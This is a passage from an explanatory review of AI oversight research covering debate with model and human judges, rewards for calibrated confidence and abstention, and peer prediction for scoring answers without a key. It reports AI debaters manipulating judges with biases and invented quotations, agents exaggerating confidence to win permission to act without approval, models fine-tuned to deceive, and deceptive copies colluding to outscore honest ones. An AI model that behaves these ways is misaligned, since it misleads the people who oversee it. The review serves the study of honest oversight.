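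The table shows the five pairs of models tested. The coding problems come from programming competitions, and ARC-AGI-2 has abstract puzzles with coloured grids. "Solves alone" is the percentage of problems that the debater and the judge each solve alone, and the gain over consultancy is in macro-F1 points.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solves alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 |
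| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Coding | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Coding | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 |

With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. A stronger debater isn't enough, since the smaller Qwen pair has a wider gap in problem-solving than the larger pair and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken.

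Where critiques helped, they mostly kept the judge from approving wrong answers, cutting the rate of such approvals by 7 to 10 points. A wrong approval does more harm in training than a wrong rejection, because it teaches the model that a flawed answer is acceptable. Elasky and colleagues note that, with five pairs, the two conditions are a hypothesis that fits the data, and that the pairs that gained were also the most capable.

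Rebuttals made no measurable difference here, although they helped DeepMind's weakened judge. This may be because the critics here were allowed to agree and weren't trained to win, so they had little reason to bluff and there was less for a rebuttal to correct. Even without training, the effect of rebuttals varied by task in Arcadia Alignment's results. They raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

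### People and models as judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so these experiments use models as judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results instead. It is therefore important to know whether model judges respond to debate as people do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave human judges and weaker AI models the same task. The judge sees two statements about a scientific or technical subject and picks the true one. One statement might be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it funded exploratory research into them and then lost interest. The judge then reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one statement, and chooses again.

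Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of 92 people. The study had 507 participants in total, split across five conditions. The margin of error on the second figure is about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also started unusually low, while the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the difference between the two changes could be the debate group returning to normal after an unlucky start.

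Results from other groups in the study make a real benefit more likely. People who read a debate and then answered a related question scored 58.4%. Another group's score rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after its members read a debate and before they discussed it with one another, although this gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. Debate probably helped people, but this study can't establish by how much.

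The table compares people with some of the models, when the models had no instruction about what to believe. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they couldn't have gained 16 points. To leave room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told half the judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and half a false one, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3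 Flash changed little. However, a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following its instructions.

The paper's title is too sweeping. Some models did correct their judgments, and in the comparison between models and people, one group of judges knew little and the other knew a lot. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had studied better-known subjects, COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, people gained less from debate in that study, and models given human personas judged better than the people did.

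Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's separate verdicts helped more than having them talk. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussion after the debate did not improve it further. When the judges were copies of one model, discussion mainly pulled them towards the majority, and those with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer adopted it.

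Carro and colleagues' debaters hadn't been trained to exploit anyone. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater tries to do so. They produced 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side used one of four devices: repeating an early impression to anchor the reader, padding, jargon, or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

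The devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for whichever side used them, so a judge swayed by them rewards manipulation rather than truth. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, since only about five people read each manipulated debate. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This selection is reasonable for a study of attacks, but it means the 8.6-point average doesn't estimate how persuasive ordinary debates are.

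Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the correct side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

Liu and colleagues told the debaters in their detective study to use manipulative devices. DeepMind's Bob started using bold type, capitals and invented quotations without being told to, because they won votes from a model. Nobody has yet trained debaters against human judges at that scale, but people in the detective study were poor at noticing manipulation. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could tell which debater had used a device, and those who could were less likely to side with that debater. Participants who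 cited the physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That may only mean that careful readers mention evidence, but it agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critique helps a judge who checks it.

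## Rewarding honest confidence and abstention

Debate and prover-verifier games protect judges that a model might fool, but even a judge that makes no mistakes can teach a model to bluff. Suppose a grader with a perfect answer key gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Training on these grades should therefore teach a model never to say that it doesn't know.

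### How grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some of these errors come from the initial training on text, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance instead, but the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model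 grades answers on a scale, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer with invented details. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

The incentive follows from simple arithmetic. It is less certain that the incentive explains why hallucinations persist, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under different grading and measure the result.

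Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). At 60% confidence, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

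Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to deduct points for errors, as some school examinations have long done, and to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best when the penalty is harsh, and one that rarely abstains does best when it is mild. If the penalty is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check it by comparing accuracy at different thresholds, without asking the model for probabilities. However, the scheme penalizes all errors equally, whether the model gets a birthday or a drug dose wrong.

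### Training one model for every threshold

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, but its error rate barely changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to GRPO, the training method that MAGIC also uses. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table gives the value for a right answer, then for a wrong one, when six of eight answers are right.

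| Threshold | Reward | Average subtracted | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −1.5 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 2.5 / −7.5 | 0.58 / −1.73 |

The division completely cancels the difference between the thresholds unless a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The penalty then grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This scaling doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, because it multiplies every reward for a question by the same positive number.

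He and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight benchmarks. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, though its accuracy still fell short of the 90% requested.

The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, which are where users most need a model to abstain. Across the thresholds, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, barely better than the 39 for a model trained only on correctness. It lost fewer points than that model under threshold scoring, apparently because it answered fewer questions.

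### Scoring a stated probability

A model can also state its confidence as a number and leave the user to decide what to do with it. Proper scoring rules reward honest numbers. Let c be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two common rules, written as penalties, are

Brier: (c − a)²

logarithmic: −log c if the answer is right, −log(1 − c) if it is wrong

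If the true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the squared term is smallest when c = p, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The logarithmic rule is proper too, because its expected penalty has slope −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. Unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A wrong answer stated with 99.9% confidence receives a penalty of about 1 under the Brier rule and 6.9 under the logarithmic rule.

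Neither rule is a good reward by itself. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this reward alone, and it became perfectly calibrated while its accuracy fell to zero.

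### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The reward is

a − (c − a)²

Its expected value is p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to

p² − (c − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence c equal to p, its chance of being right, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, with honest reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 50% chance has 0.25. If the model claims certainty about the first answer, its expected reward falls to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, which is less than it would get by reporting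 the second honestly.

Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one breaks this guarantee. An honest answer with probability p of being correct then earns an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative when p is between zero and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt at a hard question would earn on average. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next random draw from five options, training with the logarithmic penalty led it to give an invalid answer almost every time, while the Brier version predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse in this way, and scored 59.5% compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

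Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained other copies on maths. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a second model trained to estimate the first one's chance of being right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands.

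| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, second model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
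| Maths: correctness, second model | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the kind of task it was trained for, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which is what a model would get if it always claimed certainty and was wrong 37% of the time. Outside the training domain, training only on correctness left calibration worse than no training, which supports the concern about guessing. RLCR improved calibration there, but the gap of 21 to 25 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still too wide to take the stated confidence at face value.

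A model can also have a low calibration error and still report useless confidence. If it is right 62% of the time and says "62%" for every question, it has no calibration error, but users can't tell which answers to doubt. A separate measure is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 50% means the confidence gives no information. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised this from 50% to 69%. On maths, RLCR reached 67%, but training a second model to estimate confidence still did better, at 78%.

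Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without any written analysis had an error of 0.09. The gain was much smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar tasks, the original RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

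### What the successors changed

RLCR amounts to threshold training for every threshold at once, and leaves the user to apply one. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence c is above the threshold t, and earns a − t for answering, where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Integrating this score over t from 0 to c and doubling it gives 2ac − c², which is exactly the RLCR reward.

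He and colleagues compared RLCR and RLEC on threshold scoring, averaged over ten thresholds. With the 4B model, RLCR scored 0.235 and RLEC scored 0.214. With a 30B model, RLCR scored 0.236 and RLEC scored 0.261. The larger RLCR model had learned more obscure facts than the smaller one but lost over three times as many points on questions about such facts, so its run may have gone badly.

They also report that the 4B RLCR model fell short of the requested accuracy by 9.0 points on average, compared with 1.3 for RLEC. This probably overstates the problem, because the calculation seems to penalize the model for abstaining, even though abstaining produces no wrong answers. RLCR's shortfall was exactly 9.0 points on four of the eight benchmarks, including one where it got 93% of questions right. This would happen if the model never claimed 90% confidence, and so answered nothing at the highest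 threshold, and the calculation counted its accuracy there as zero.

A more persistent weakness is that models state only a few round numbers. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model gave every confidence to one decimal place, so a user couldn't distinguish 0.72 from 0.68. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster at the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the numbers that the model already produces. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* therefore replaces the written number with an output that training can adjust directly, and reports better accuracy and calibration on maths and code.

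Other successors change what the confidence reward acts on. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the two separately. In its tests, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.05 on MATH-500, where the model got 90% right, but 0.22 on the 2024 AIME competition, where it got 33% right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning process, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model give a distribution over several answers instead of a single answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar reward in a system that pairs a small model with a large one. These methods need known answers for training, whereas peer prediction scores a model's answers against those of other models.

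### When confidence also buys permission

The proof for RLCR assumes that stated confidence affects only the score. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves a similar result for another family of scoring rules and explicitly excludes agents with other incentives. But if a company lets an AI agent act alone only when it reports high confidence, and also rewards it for tasks completed alone, the agent has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

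Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse this conflict in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. Suppose a successful action is worth 6 to the company, a failure costs it 4, and giving the task to a person is worth 0. If p is the probability of success, acting is worthwhile when 6p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 0.4. The agent receives a Brier penalty, so reporting a confidence c instead of p increases its penalty by (c − p)² on average. It also earns 0.09 if it is allowed to act.

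If the company approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a 20% chance of success can claim 40%. It loses 0.04 by exaggerating but gains the 0.09 prize for approval. The company loses 2 on average when it approves such a task. Every task with a chance above 10% gets approved, because the agent gains by exaggerating whenever the prize exceeds the squared difference between its true chance and the threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They conclude that an agent can't always combine choosing the most useful action, reporting its exact chance of success and acting without a person's approval if some of its best actions fall below the threshold.

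A gentler approval rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company approves each task with a probability equal to the reported confidence. The agent then adds 4.5 percentage points to each report, except near 100%, and the company could subtract them. But a task with a 20% chance of success would still get approval almost a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule is best for the company. They also prove that any rule that sorts the tasks perfectly must leave some reports dishonest.

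Their solution is to raise the bar to allow for the exaggeration. They set it so that an agent with exactly a 40% chance loses as much by exaggerating to reach the bar as it gains from permission, which gives (bar − 0.4)² = 0.09 and a bar of 0.7.

| True chance | Cost of claiming 0.7 | Report | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.7 (a tie) | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | Yes |
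| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | no need | 0.8 | Yes |

The company now approves exactly the tasks it should, but the confidence reports still aren't honest. A report of 70% can mean the true chance is anywhere from 40% to 70%, so anyone who uses the number for another purpose, such as setting an insurance premium, will be badly misled.

This workaround also requires the company to know how much the agent values permission relative to accuracy. If permission is worth 0.16 to the agent, a bar of 0.7 lets through tasks with a chance of success as low as 30%, and if it is worth 0.04, the bar blocks every task below 50%. A developer can read this ratio from the reward formula only if training gave the agent no other reason to prefer acting alone. The value of permission must also be no more than 0.36 in this example, because above that an agent with a chance below 40% could gain by claiming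 100%. The theory assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success, that the company fixes its rule in advance, and that the score still applies when the company refuses permission, although in practice nobody may learn whether a refused action would have worked.

Checking reports against outcomes exposes exaggeration only slowly. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with error rates of 5%. Ordinary calibration tests can miss exaggeration altogether. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, an agent that always reports 70% meets the threshold every time and has no calibration error.

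These papers are preprints by an overlapping group of authors and rely partly on one another. The basic conflict is well established, as Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge by crediting earlier work on experts who care about the decisions their forecasts influence. The raised bar is newer, and the argument for it is mathematical. Lovén and colleagues also report that an experiment with 540 configurations strongly confirmed their predictions, and that the results held on two further families of open models. However, the experiment picked the best of several outputs by a combined reward, and a reward that is larger for high reports will favour outputs that contain them. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn to exaggerate in training.

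The conflict doesn't undermine RLCR as Damani and colleagues trained it, since they didn't reward the model for getting permission to act. It would arise if a developer later added such a reward. The same problem applies to confidence thresholds. With t = 0.75, a half-point bonus for answering at all would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 62.5%. Lovén and colleagues suggest separating the roles, so that the system reporting the confidence has no stake in whether the action goes ahead.

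## Scoring answers against other models' answers: peer prediction

For many questions, nobody learns the right answer in time to train a model, if at all. Peer prediction is a way to reward honesty without knowing the right answer. It scores each answer by how well it helps predict what someone else will say.

### From product ratings to a truth serum

The simplest rule, which pays two people whenever they agree, fails for online ratings, as *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) explains. An eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a popular seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she expects to earn more by reporting a good experience too.

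In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Good products please 85% of buyers and poor ones please 45%. A disappointed buyer can calculate that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being pleased. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she should claim to be pleased.

Their mechanism turns each rating into a forecast of another buyer's rating and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. "Disappointed" becomes a forecast of 54% that the other buyer is pleased, and "pleased" becomes 71%. The disappointed buyer believes 54%, so under the logarithmic rule she expects a score of −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the program's forecasts.

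Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is every buyer saying "pleased" whatever happened. Each buyer would score log 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the honest buyers' average of −0.63. A buyer who switched to "disappointed" would score only −0.62. The program must also be given all the probabilities in advance.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for that knowledge by asking respondents to predict one another's answers. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 35% of a group name Canberra as Australia's capital and 65% name Sydney. Those who say Sydney expect 10% of the group to say Canberra, while those who say Canberra know the usual mistake and expect 30%. The average prediction for Canberra is 17%, well below the actual 35%, so Canberra gets the higher score even though most people said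 Sydney.

*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* applied the same idea to a language model in 2023. According to the paper, the theory of incentives for crowds doesn't apply exactly, because a language model is very different from a crowd of agents.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use several models instead. They adapted a mechanism that Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu had designed for three people. One round goes like this:

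1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The program picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, reads the question and assigns a probability to the target's exact answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer too, and assigns a new probability to the target's answer.
5. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

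The program repeats this for each pair of participants and each expert, and averages the results. Before each prediction, it shows the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, as examples of how they usually answer. The expert never has to judge whether an answer is right. The answers contain several hundred words of reasoning, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning and only slightly on the final answer.

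The hope is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict a badly informed one, but not the reverse. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues use the example of a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say that it turns three times, but the right answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who says three has no reason to expect a four. But the expert has to draw that inference from the source's text. An answer that explains the common mistake may help it predict "three", but "four" alone probably won't.

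### What honesty and lying earn

Suppose two honest models agree 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and each answer is equally common. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives each possible target answer a probability of 50%. Afterwards it gives 80% to the source's answer and 20% to the other. The source therefore earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 nats when the two answers match and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 nats when they don't.

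An honest source facing an honest target averages 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. The table gives the averages for other combinations, assuming the expert still expects honest answers.

| Source | Target | Source's average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.193 |
| Reverses its answer | Honest | −0.639 |
| Always says "yes" | Honest | −0.223 |
| Reverses its answer | Reverses its answer | 0.193 |
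| Always says "yes" | Always says "yes" | 0.470 |

A model scores much lower if it is the only one lying, or if it ignores the question. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium here, provided all the participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how everyone's answers relate. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives the participants a higher expected payoff.

The proof relies on the fact that honest participants' scores equal the mutual information between their answers, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. Changing a true answer can't add information about another model's answer, but it can leave the amount unchanged. For example, two models that both reverse every answer get exactly the same score as two honest models. By the theorem, then, no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but a dishonest one can score just as high.

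In the last row of the table, two models that always say "yes" earn more than twice the honest payoff. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats the expert as a player too, with a reward for accurate predictions. Such an expert would learn to predict "yes" with certainty before reading the source's answer, and the payoff would fall to zero. A fixed expert may not adapt in this way. In the experiments the expert's weights stayed fixed, so it could adjust to a change in the participants' behaviour only through the earlier answers in its prompt.

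According to the theorem, every agent gets the highest payoff, but the proof covers only the participants. An expert rewarded for accuracy does best when the participants all give the same answer every time, because their answers are then easiest to predict.

If the target is honest with probability q and otherwise reverses its answer, the source's expected payoff is higher for honesty than for reversing only when q is above 1/2, as in the Canberra game without the bonus for truth. Peer prediction can therefore keep a group honest when most of its members already are, but the same payoffs favour lying when most members lie.

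### When the models don't share the same beliefs

The result depends heavily on the assumption of shared beliefs. If the expert wrongly thought the two models in the example agree only 20% of the time, the payoffs would swap, and an honest source would average −0.639 while a lying one averaged 0.193. Real models have different training data, and a small expert won't detect the connections between answers that a large model detects.

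Qiu and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which each participant's and expert's beliefs are an independent draw from the same population. With enough of both, tailoring a lie to one particular expert's mistakes stops paying. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by lying. The numbers of participants and of experts must each be at least

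(16(I + L)/ε) · log[(I + L)/ε + |A|/δ]

where I limits how far one answer can change the log-probability of another, L limits how far two agents' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers.

For a question with four options, with I and L both equal to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. Scoring one question with that many would take over three billion rounds. (The proof refers to a bound with ε², which would require even more participants and experts.) For free text of about a thousand characters, the formula gives more than a million participants and as many experts. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Qiu and colleagues found that adding participants or experts improved the detection of lies. But their training experiment used four participants and one expert, too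 few for the theorem's guarantee to apply, so its success is evidence about the models they used.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including maths, law and medicine. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using the answer key.

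The participants were four copies of the original Llama, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth of Llama's parameters. For each question the program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and the damaged model trained on 120,000 such pairs with DPO. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on pairs chosen by a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10, whether the judge was the same SmolLM or Mistral-7B, which is about fifty times larger.

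Surprisingly, a model as weak as SmolLM-135M can supply a useful training signal. But the task suited the method, because three of the four participants were honest and the damaged model only had to return to answers that the original Llama already gave. When Qiu and colleagues trained an undamaged Llama the same way, it changed little. The experiment shows that peer prediction can restore truthfulness, but it doesn't show whether the method can teach a model anything new.

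They also take the result as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure. The pressure was mild, since the program had collected and scored all the answers before training began. The model could not try new answers on the expert and keep whatever raised the score. Alice learned to impersonate the judge in DeepMind's debate experiments through that kind of trial and error.

### Weak experts, strong liars

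A separate set of tests measured how well the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some were instructed to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

Detection generally improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Judges got worse as the gap grew, and did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who listens to an informant. A juror who can solve the case alone hardly needs the informant, so a lie has little effect on the juror's prediction. A lie does much more damage when the juror can't solve the case and has to rely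 on the testimony.

The trend is uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion, and 74% when it had 7 billion.

Detecting a deceptive participant is also easier than recognising a correct answer. The next table shows how well each method's scores correlate with whether the answers were correct, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

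| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but it requires the known answers that peer prediction was meant to avoid, and the chosen expert must also work well on questions without them.

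Even a useful score tends to have a low correlation with a yes-or-no outcome. Averaging the scores by subject raised the correlation with accuracy to about 0.8 for maths and biology, but the correlation was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best on reasoning, where answers are often easy to check without it.

Prompts or fine-tuning produced nearly all the deception in these experiments. The exception was MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human approval. Small experts also detected its deception better than large ones did. No participant had learned to deceive by being trained on the peer-prediction score itself, but a developer who used the score as a reward would have to worry about that kind of deception.

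The method also uses more compute than a judge. Scoring two 8B models on all the questions with a 7B expert took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge grading one model.

### When liars are half the group

The payoffs in the yes-or-no example suggest that dishonest models could outscore honest ones if they were in the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this using four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral-7B as the expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored better.

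A smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, gave better results. Honest copies still scored higher when two of the four copies were lying, but the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also checked what each copy would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. In this comparison, honesty scored higher overall, however many of the other copies were lying.

One possible explanation is that the deceptive models in these tests were neither told nor trained to coordinate their lies. A free-form question has many wrong answers, and models that lie independently may choose different ones, which don't help to predict each other. Honest models can all converge on the same truth. This would also explain why the method held up in a test with three honest and three deceptive models from three different families. Models that learned to tell the same lie would not have this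 disadvantage.

Qiu and colleagues again propose a large and varied group as a defence, because a conspiracy is harder to organise in one. They recommend the same for another gap in the theory, which arises when a model knows something unconnected to what any other participant knows. Revealing it can't improve anyone's predictions, so the score gives the model no reason to reveal it. In their slides, they describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions" and list resistance to collusion as future work.

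### When honest models share a mistake

Models can agree on a false answer without colluding, because they learned it from the same text. Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes, and the theorem holds even when that belief is a common misconception. In the yes-or-no example, a source scores 0.470 if it shares the target's mistake and −0.916 if it gives the right answer.

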